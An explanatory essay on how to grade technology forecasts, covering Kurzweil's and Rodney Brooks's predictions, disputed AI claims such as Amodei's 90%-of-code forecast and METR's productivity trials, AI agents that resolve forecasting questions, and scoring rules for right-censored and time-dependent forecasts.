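The last choice is which predictions to grade. Kurzweil complained that one critic had listed three of his accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out nearly all of the 127 successes he claimed. He was right that nobody can work out a success rate from a hand-picked list, but such a list can still refute a claim. If all seven predictions that Anissimov questioned had clearly failed, Kurzweil's claim that only three of the 108 failed would have been false.

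Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one he couldn't classify. If 86% of all the predictions had deserved to pass, a random sample of ten would contain five or fewer passes less than 1% of the time, so the low score probably came from stricter grading rather than an unlucky sample.

### The predictions for 2019

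Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and a larger group of volunteers. Thirty-four people returned a total of 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded every statement. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, they were to use their intuitive reading of anything ambiguous and ignore the effects of COVID-19. They were also to ignore how specific or trivial a statement was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would count as true.

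The volunteers judged 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and could not decide on 10%. In the table, "right" includes "weakly true" and "essentially correct", and some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Partial or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
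| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's predictions probably got worse as he looked further ahead, but the comparison isn't exact. Different judges graded the later predictions, and they had to use the world as it was in 2019, without the two-year grace period that the first judges had allowed.

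Armstrong also published the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. On the scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"), it is 0 if all the judges agree and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The standard deviation averaged 0.97, so judges typically differed by about one step on the scale. The spread matters because an average grade of 3 could mean either that every judge was undecided or that they split evenly between "true" and "false".

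The judges disagreed most (with a standard deviation of 1.7) about the claim that computation would be everywhere, so that a student's lack of a computer would be "rarely an issue". A judge could call this true if they thought of university students with phones and library computers, or false if they thought of families who couldn't afford a laptop. The judges disagreed next most (1.6) about whether electronic memory would have "fully replaced" hard disks and other devices with moving parts. By 2019 many laptops had no hard disk, but data centres still used hard disks in huge numbers. Armstrong considered the prediction simply false, and the judges who disagreed with him presumably gave little weight to the word "fully".

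The statement that people would recognise that the brain has many specialised regions drew the most "cannot decide" grades. Scientists already knew this in 1999, so the judges may have been unsure whether to mark it true or reject it as a prediction.

The judges agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These were about virtual reality and similar technology. One, for example, claimed that phone calls would "routinely" include three-dimensional images. "Routinely" is no more precise than "commonly", but the prediction was false on any reasonable reading. The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

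### Credit for long shots

Armstrong thought that even 30% correct would be a respectable record for Kurzweil's predictions, because guessing would not have got half of them right. Most specific claims about the world ten years ahead turn out to be false. Kurzweil wrote in 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks, that most conflicts in 2009 would be between nations and smaller bands of terrorists. Someone who gets thirty out of a hundred claims that specific right may know a great deal.

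It is hard to work out how unlikely the claims were. When readers asked Armstrong how he had calculated the success rate to expect by chance, he said it was a subjective impression. Comparing Kurzweil's predictions with chance is also too easy a test. It is fairer to compare them with what informed people expected at the time. Rennie did this with a 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals of a national online service called Minitel, and in the United States about 40 online services had 750,000 customers, so the prediction was less remarkable than it sounds now.

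One reader of Armstrong's results remembered reading the book in high school, soon after it came out, and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. Notes like these would make a good baseline because hindsight could not have influenced them. Comparing Kurzweil's record with them would still undervalue his work in thinking of the predictions, which is harder than agreeing or disagreeing with them.

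The Brier score helps to separate Kurzweil's choice of claims from his confidence in them. Suppose that 30% of the claims came true and that a sceptic in 1999 had given each one a 5% chance. The sceptic would score 0.27. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, but if his flat statements count as 100%, he would score 0.70. A reader who treated the claims as possibilities and gave each a 30% chance would score 0.21, the best of the three. In this example, the book would have been useful to a reader who didn't share Kurzweil's certainty. Armstrong reached a similar verdict when he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

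### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made his predictions much easier to grade. On 1 January 2018 he published a list about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He predicted that each development would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. He has left the wording unchanged and promised to grade the list every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though they were a little too optimistic overall.

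Some predictions leave little room for dispute. Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

Brooks also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He created a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking his prediction wrong. It covers cases where something seems to have happened but companies haven't delivered what they promised. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, and Brooks says that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean that no human would help. His best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo cars blocked junctions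 while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights.

Brooks's critics reply that nothing Waymo achieved would satisfy him as long as its cars could contact a human. They point out that in 2024 the company reported about 10,000 miles of driving in California for every "disengagement", when a car returns to manual control. His defenders answer that remote advice doesn't count as a disengagement. Brooks says people believe that staff give such advice every few miles, but the companies don't publish the figure. Publishing it might not settle the argument, because he didn't say in 2018 how much help would be too much.

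Another dispute is about home robots. Brooks predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He says none has, and he excludes small four-legged robots because they are unsafe near children and can do nothing except scramble about. Critics object that the original prediction didn't mention safety or usefulness. Some readers defend the exclusion by arguing that a robot that charges through clutter isn't navigating around it.

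Brooks is strict about what counts as driverless but more generous with his prediction that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts this as correct because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became famous in 2023. Yet these models are a form of deep learning, and he says in the same scorecard that they are built on the same sort of networks. Both readings helped his score. He may have reached both honestly, but an independent judge would have had less reason to favour him.

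Brooks doesn't always choose the reading that suits him. In the summer of 2026, he graded seven predictions before their dates arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This time he counted services with remote helpers, which made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He still marked it correct, because Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would then have had only a year to reach 50.

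"No earlier than" predictions also have a built-in advantage, because they come true if nothing happens. A prediction that people will not settle on Mars before 2036 is just as correct if they arrive in 2037 as if they never go. Marking it correct shows only that Brooks was right to reject earlier dates. That was worth doing in 2018, when many car executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Brooks tracks 20 such promises and says that none has come true, although the dates for 18 had passed by the start of 2026. However, he also judges those promises himself, using his own strict definition of self-driving.

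### Studies of many forecasts at once

In a 1967 book, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called 100 innovations very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 with a panel of experts, who judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the cost and power of computers.

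In 2013, Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared technology forecasts by method, time span and other features. Forecasts based on numerical methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. The team also recorded how much they had to interpret each forecast before grading it, and forecasts in government documents needed the most interpretation. Mullins published a study of long-term forecasts in 2018.

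Also in 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory assessed predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They rated the predictions quite accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as weapons.

Muehlhauser reviewed this research and thought it was weak evidence about how well people can forecast the distant future. Besides the vague wording and the missing probabilities and baselines, he pointed out that the forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate. He also noted that few of the studies could show what made some forecasts more accurate than others. For example, forecasters choose numerical methods mostly for quantities that already have good data and a steady trend, so those forecasts might have been more accurate whatever the method.

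## What if the facts are secret, unmeasured or disputed?

Kurzweil's graders disagreed mainly about his wording, because they could look up most of the facts. For some recent AI forecasts, the date has passed but the facts needed to judge them are unavailable. Companies keep some of these facts secret, and others are hard to measure even for people with all the records.

### How large are the biggest training runs?

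Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of calculations on specialised chips. Forecasters often predict how large that number will be, because models trained with more computing power have usually been more capable. The leading companies rarely publish it, so outsiders have to estimate it:

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is how many calculations each chip can do per second at full speed, $u$ is the share of that speed the company achieves, and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose each chip can do $10^{15}$ calculations per second. If 50,000 chips ran for 60 days at 30% of full speed, the total would be about $8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations. If 200,000 chips ran for 120 days at 50%, the total would be about $10^{27}$, 13 times as many. An outsider who can't rule out either possibility can't grade a forecast that the run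 would pass $5 \times 10^{26}$. She could still mark a forecast of $10^{28}$ as false, because that is far above both totals.

The AI Futures Project, a research group, faced this problem when it checked its own scenario of rapid AI progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But it called its uncertainty extremely wide and couldn't rule out a bigger run.

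An inspector with access to a company's records could do better. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the data covered computing power, and METR was sure that faster growth in computing power did not explain why Anthropic's models had been improving faster. But Anthropic had the right to redact the public report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

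Outsiders therefore have to trust METR. An inspector who only had to decide whether a training run passed a stated threshold might face fewer redactions, because competitors would learn less from a yes or no than from an exact figure.

### How much does AI speed up programmers?

METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 to find out whether AI tools save programmers time. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Anyone who relied on their impressions to judge a forecast would have wrongly concluded that AI saved them time.

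In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

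Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on the impressions that proved wrong in the first trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey that Anthropic cited in a risk report, and also criticised the survey's sample size and framing.

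The largest self-reported gains come from informal polls of Anthropic staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

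Another approach is to start from something countable. In July METR (2026) tried to infer how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become from an eightfold rise in the code they produced. The simplest version of its model is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the rise in code output, $\beta$ is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI, and $U$ is their overall gain. If coding took half their time, an eightfold rise in code would make them about 2.8 times as productive. If it took 30%, the gain would be about 1.9 times. METR's full model also allows for how easily extra code can replace other work, but this makes little difference when the rise is eightfold. With half the time spent on coding, doubling or halving the ease of replacement only moves the answer to about 2.9 or 2.7. The model does assume that the extra code is as useful as the old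 code, which is doubtful if people ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write.

The newest measurement, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, covers the whole company. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. These figures may be too high, because the tests cover tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

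Suppose someone had forecast that AI would at least double programmers' speed by March 2026. The survey supports that forecast, but the second trial contradicts it, since even the returning developers worked only about 1.2 times as fast. METR has doubts about both figures, so a careful judge would leave the question open.

### Did AI write 90% of the code?

In a much-quoted prediction from March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that by March 2026 "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. The word "may" makes the second claim almost impossible to prove wrong, but the first had a deadline of September 2025.

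Amodei didn't specify which code he meant. He introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which suggests he meant Anthropic's code, but he also described a "world" where AI writes the code, which suggests he meant everyone's code. He also didn't say whether to count only code that programmers merge into a shared code base, or to include scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, estimated the shares of code written by AI at Anthropic about seven months after the prediction. Figures for other programmers appear in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*, a survey by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, and a study in the journal Science described by Fortune (2026).

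| Code counted | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code in some Anthropic teams | About 90%, autumn 2025 | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50%, autumn 2025 | Redwood Research |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50%, autumn 2025 | Redwood Research |
| New code at Google | 50%, autumn 2025 | The Decoder |
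| Merged code at more than 500 organisations | About 30%, early 2026, by developers' own estimates | DX |
| Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub, US | About 29%, published January 2026 | Fortune |

In October 2025, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research concluded that the prediction was probably false even for Anthropic, and expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which judged the prediction against all code everywhere and gave it an F. A year after the prediction, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei wasn't exactly right, but that the 90% figure might well be true if measured by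 lines of code.

Redwood Research considered it charitable to apply the prediction only to Anthropic. One participant in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei* doubted this, because companies that write a lot of routine software might use AI even more. The figures for other companies don't support that, at least on average. On the most natural reading, which counts merged code, the prediction had not come true by its deadline, either at Anthropic or in general.

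For Anthropic, Amodei's prediction was late but not hopeless. By January 2026, a company spokesperson put the share of its code written by AI at 70% to 90%, though Boris Cherny, the head of its coding product, wrote on X that it was "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune. Amodei also fairly complained that some critics thought the prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. When he made the prediction, he had also said that programmers would still need to decide what the software should do.

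Even if we knew what percentage of the code AI wrote, we still wouldn't know how much it helped. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value.

### Has AGI arrived?

AGI forecasts are harder to judge because people disagree about the definition of AGI as well as the facts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. The two milestones sound alike, but the later one also requires employers to adopt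 the machines.

Forecasters can avoid arguing about the definition by replacing it with a list of tests. A Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, for example, requires a single system to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and on puzzles about pronouns, and master the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Anyone can check such a list, but a system might pass every test and still be unable to do most office jobs, or be able to do those jobs and fail the list because nobody had tested it on the video game. Sarma and colleagues warn that models often reach the top scores on leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions find their way into training data. A list written today may therefore be too easy by the time it is used to judge a forecast.

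A panel of experts could judge the whole range of a system's abilities instead. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A panel's verdict would depend heavily on its members. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The panellists might also raise their standards as they got used to what AI could do.

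Forecasters in a 2022 tournament predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Relying on one person avoids the split vote a panel could produce, but Bostrom could change his definition of AGI or die before the question was settled.

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it did, and the economist Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that he considered OpenAI's o3 model to be AGI. But Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years, and The Indian Express still called it hypothetical in November 2026.

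METR's findings at Anthropic support the second group if AGI has to do demanding work alone. KSL reported that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But someone who thinks AGI only has to be competent across a wide range of subjects could accept this and still say that AGI arrived years ago.

### How wrong rulings change the scores

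When a judge makes random mistakes, confident forecasters' scores suffer most, under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. Suppose that 95% of a large set of predicted events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 95% probability, and a less accurate one gives every event 90%. The judge then gets a random 5% of the rulings wrong.

| Probability given every time | Brier score, correct rulings | Brier score, 5% of rulings reversed |
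|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.088 |
| 90% | 0.0500 | 0.086 |

With correct rulings the 95% forecaster has the better (lower) score. With the mistakes she has the worse one, because the judge now records only 90.5% of the events as having happened. In general, if an event has probability $q$ and the judge reverses a share $e$ of rulings, the report with the best expected score is

$$q + e(1 - 2q)$$

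which is closer to 50% than $q$ is. A grader who knows the error rate can correct for it, as with other noisy stand-ins for the truth, but usually nobody knows the error rate for questions like the ones about AGI.

Mistakes do more damage when they consistently favor one side. If a judge marks a forecast false whenever she finds no announcement that it came true, she will reward people who doubted that a company would carry out a huge training run, even if the company did so in secret.

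Cancelling every unclear question can distort the scores too. Suppose companies announce some of their record training runs, but nobody can ever prove that no such run took place. The judge will then score only the questions where a record is known to have happened and cancel the rest, so a forecaster who always predicted a record would never be marked wrong. Paleka and colleagues recommend that people who test forecasting systems on past questions keep only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer.

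### Letting AI agents do the ruling

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person took an average of 13 minutes to rule on each question, even with AI assistance. At that rate, ruling on the paper's full set of 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours.

They had AI agents do the work instead. The questions were about events between October and December 2025, and in January 2026 three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and ruled on each question. When the three disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided. The agents ruled that 436 of the events had happened and 1,058 had not, and they cancelled five questions.

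An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the rulings, chosen at random, and found four errors. Two rulings gave the wrong answer, and two answered questions that the agents should have cancelled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, but with a sample this small the true rate could be from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 4% of their questions needed cancelling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

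The agents struggled to establish that something had not happened, especially if it was too obscure to make the news. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no search results about such additions and concluded that there had been none. They needed to search the Treasury's database, but most agents at the time had trouble with search forms. Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which limited how much voting helped.

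An error rate of about 5% is good for such a large and varied set of questions, but Bosse and colleagues had selected them carefully. Their system drafted 14,073 questions and kept only those that other AI agents judged to be very clear and almost certain to be resolvable. The question "Has AGI arrived?" would have failed that selection. Agents like these could resolve thousands of ordinary forecasts about AI, but they can't find a figure that a company has never published.

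### Reporting a range of scores

A grader who can't establish the facts can still calculate the score under each plausible version of them. Redwood Research interpreted Amodei's prediction as giving about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of the code within six months. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.12 if the prediction came true and 0.42 if it did not. The lower, better score requires a generous choice of which code to count.

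The same method works for a set of forecasts. Suppose two people make the same ten predictions, one giving each an 80% chance and the other 60%. Six come true, two fail and two are in dispute.

| Probability given every time | Both disputed predictions true | One true, one false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Nobody can say which forecasts were more accurate until someone settles the disputed predictions. A grader could assign a probability to each possible outcome and weight the scores accordingly, but the winner would then depend on the grader's opinion.

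Sometimes the dispute doesn't affect the ranking. Imagine a third forecaster who also gave the disputed predictions 80%, but gave 90% to the six that came true and 50% to the two that failed. Her score is between 0.06 and 0.18. That overlaps the first forecaster's range of 0.16 to 0.28, but she beats him by about 0.10 however the disputed predictions turned out. Graders should therefore compare forecasters under each version of the facts, rather than checking whether their ranges overlap.

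A forecast of a number can also be judged when the true figure is known only as a range. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with 1.3 to 3 plausible. Within that plausible range, Greenblatt's forecast was too low unless the true figure is 1.3, the top of his own range. If the true figure is 3, even the top of his range was less than half of it.

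## What can be judged before the predicted date arrives?

If a forecaster gives a probability for each date, graders in 2026 can start checking the claims about the years before 2040, even though they can't yet score the forecast about 2040 itself.

### What three empty years show

Suppose two people forecast when a company will first sell a robot that can do all the housework in an ordinary home. Forecaster A gives it a 10% chance of happening in each year if it hasn't happened already, and forecaster B gives it 30%. Three years pass and nobody sells one. A had given that outcome a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, and B 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. Three years without a sale were therefore about twice as probable under A's forecast, so someone who had thought the two equally credible should now put about 68% on A's forecast and 32% on B's.

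This is real but modest evidence. B's own forecast implied a one-in-three chance of three empty years, so he can fairly say that he was a little unlucky. Ten empty years would be much harder for him to explain, because they would favour A by about twelve to one.

Statisticians call an event like this right-censored. It hadn't happened when observation stopped, so they know only that it happens later, if at all. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They can't leave those patients out, because that would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

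A period in which the predicted event doesn't happen can help us choose between two forecasts only if they disagreed about that period. If a third forecaster agreed with A about the first three years but expected a breakthrough in the fourth, three years without the robot would not help us choose between them. Someone who said "never" gave those three years without the robot a probability of 100%, so the evidence favours her forecast over A's by about 1.4 to one. That ratio will keep growing until the robot goes on sale.

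### Scoring the elapsed window

A grader comparing many forecasters over many events needs a scoring rule that works when some of the events haven't happened. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) describe one in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where forecasters predict when a river will reach flood level. The forecasts run seven days ahead, and more than 81% of the time the rivers in the study didn't reach even the lowest flood level in that period.

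Their method scores only the period that has elapsed. At each moment $s$, the grader takes the probability $F(s)$ that the forecaster had given to the event happening by then. She compares it with $y(s)$, which is 0 until the event happens and 1 from then on. She squares the gap and adds up the squares until the cut-off date $\tau$:

$$S = \int_0^{\tau} \left(F(s) - y(s)\right)^2 ds$$

Each squared gap is a Brier score for the question "will it have happened by now?", so lower is better. Without the cut-off, this is a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability score. In yearly steps, the two robot forecasts score as follows:

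| End of year | A's probability so far | Squared gap | B's probability so far | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.04 | 51% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.07 | 66% | 0.43 |
| Total | | 0.12 | | 0.78 |

If a company had started selling the robot in the second year, B would have won, with 0.45 to A's 1.20.

The rule is proper for the elapsed years and does not score what a forecaster said about later ones. The logarithmic score also has a version for elapsed time, which gives 0.32 for A and 1.07 for B after three years without the event.

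As long as nothing has happened, the elapsed-window score ranks forecasters by how late they expected the event, and a forecast of "never" gets a perfect 0. The rule is still fair to B on average. If his 30% a year is correct, there is a 66% chance that the robot arrives within three years, and his expected score over all possible outcomes is 0.69, better than A's 0.98. But a single window in which nothing happens can put the worse forecaster ahead, so a grader who wants to measure skill needs many events, some of which have happened.

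Scoring only the events that have already happened can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Taggart and colleagues tested this by simulating when 10,000 products would fail. Two forecasters knew the same part of each product's history, but one interpreted it correctly and the other expected failures too soon. When the grader scored only the 21% or so of products that had failed within four months, the second forecaster did better, with 0.24 to the first one's 0.32 (lower is better). When the grader scored all 10,000 products over the first six months, the first forecaster did better, with 0.23 to 0.28. If a grader ignores events that haven't happened, forecasters do best by predicting that every event will happen before the cut-off.

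The simulation also showed that an interim lead can be temporary. One forecaster had less information but used it correctly, and another had more but expected failures too late. The second forecaster did better over six months (0.38 against 0.44) but slightly worse over twelve (0.94 against 0.92). The method also assumes a fixed cut-off, so a grader should choose it in advance. If she waits until a breakthrough makes the news to announce the scores, the cut-off favors whoever expected the breakthrough.

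### Why median dates can be scored and mean dates can't

Many forecasters give a single date instead of a probability for every year. If the date is a median, meaning the event is as likely to come before it as after it, a grader can score it at the cut-off. B's median is the second year and A's is the seventh. After three years without the event, B's date is at least one year too early, and A has no penalty yet.

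A grader can score other percentiles in the same way, but with different penalties for early and late events. If a forecaster names a date by which she is 90% sure the event will have happened, the penalty for each year the event comes after that date is nine times the penalty for each year it comes before. A grader can score a range, such as "a 50% chance that it happens between 2029 and 2036, and 25% on either side", by adding the penalties for its two ends.

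A mean date is different because it depends on what the forecaster expects after the cut-off. Suppose two people each give a 90% chance that something will happen in exactly one year. For the other 10%, one says it will take 11 years and the other says 41. Their mean waiting times are two years and five years. During the first ten years, both give the same probability to everything a grader could observe. So no formula based on those ten years can make "two years" the best answer for the first person and "five years" the best for the second. Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule of this kind can work for means in general. Both people have the same median, one year, so the problem doesn't arise for medians.

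If a forecaster thinks an event might never happen, their expected date for it is not finite. Surveys about AI are therefore more useful to later graders if they ask for a median date, or for the probability that the event will happen by each of several fixed dates, instead of an expected date.

### Why early tallies flatter people who expected fast change

A forecast that something will happen by the end of 2030 can be proved right in 2027 but can't be proved wrong until 2030 is over, so anyone who counts results before then will find only successes.

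Suppose there are 100 such questions about different technologies at the start of 2026. Forty of the events will happen, eight in each of the next five years. A cautious forecaster gives every question 40%, which matches the share of events that will happen, and a bold one gives every question 90%. Both spread their probabilities evenly over the five years.

| What the grader scores | Cautious (40%) | Bold (90%) |
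|---|---|---|
| After two years, only the 16 questions that have come true | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| After two years, the elapsed window for all 100 questions | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| After five years, all 100 questions | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The bold forecaster was much worse than the cautious one, despite looking almost perfect in the first row. The elapsed-window score ranks them correctly after only two years because it includes the 84 events that hadn't happened.

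Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, call this "surprisingly early bias". They avoided it by using only questions whose outcome had to be known by the time they collected the data. The bias is reversed for predictions that something will not happen before a certain year, like many of Rodney Brooks's. Events can only prove such predictions wrong before that year, not right, so an early tally makes doubters look less accurate than they are.

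### Impatient forecasters

The timing of rewards can also change what forecasters say. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe only if a point earned now is worth the same to them as a point earned later. Most forecasting sites award points as soon as they know the outcome, so a forecaster on a "by year X" question gets her points sooner if the event happens early.

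Hoga and Lehmann explain the effect with a best-of-three match in which Alice has already won the first game against Bob. A forecaster states the probability that Alice will win the match. Alice could win after the second game, but Bob can't win until after the third. Let $p$ be the true probability that Alice wins the match, and $e$ the probability that she wins it in the second game. The forecaster values points paid after the second game at $1+r$ times the same points paid after the third. Under the Brier score, her best report is

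$$G = \frac{p + er}{1 + er}$$

If the players are evenly matched, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the match and a 50% chance of winning it in the second game. A forecaster who values the earlier points one and a half times as much ($r = 0.5$) should report (0.75 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25), which is 80%. A forecast that is too low may lose her points soon, while one that is too high can only lose her points later. If she were asked for Bob's chance instead, she would have an incentive to report less than she believes.

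The same incentive affects forecasts of dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, and discounts later rewards by 10% a year. She does best by reporting a 62% chance that it happens in the first five years, though she believes the chance is 50%. If she were infinitely impatient, she would put all her probability on the earliest date she thought possible.

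To see whether people behave like this, Hoga and Lehmann studied questions on Metaculus, which awards reputation points soon after each question is settled. They compared 775 questions about events with a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 about events that could happen early, such as whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before his term ended. Their main analysis compares the two sets of forecasts made by each of 202 forecasters who had answered many questions of both kinds, and uses weights to balance the topics.

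Forecasts for events with a fixed date were close to the truth. When such events happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9%. When events that could happen early did so 30% of the time, it was 36.4%. The gap was wider for likely events, because those that happened 70% of the time got an average forecast of 79%. (These averages come from a straight line fitted to the data, which works badly at the extremes. For events that happened 90% of the time, it implies an impossible average forecast of 100.4%.)

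The forecasts were too high, but impatience may not be the whole reason. The formula turns 70% into 79% only if points received early are worth at least 1.6 times as much as points received late. Half of the forecasts were for no more than 118 days ahead, and few people are that impatient over a few months. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that forecasters exaggerate less than they could because they want to be honest. If so, forecasters would have to be even more impatient for impatience to explain the forecasts.

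Alternatively, forecasters may sincerely expect too much to happen. Hoga and Lehmann doubt this because forecasts tended to be too low when Metaculus asked whether something would *not* happen, which they find hard to explain as a bias in thinking. This pattern rules out a simple habit of giving high numbers, but an honest mistake would produce it too, since someone who overestimates the chance of a war will also underestimate the chance of no war. Either way, high probabilities on "by year X" questions deserve a little suspicion. Hoga and Lehmann expect the distortion to be larger over longer periods, but they couldn't check because most of the long-range questions on Metaculus are still open.

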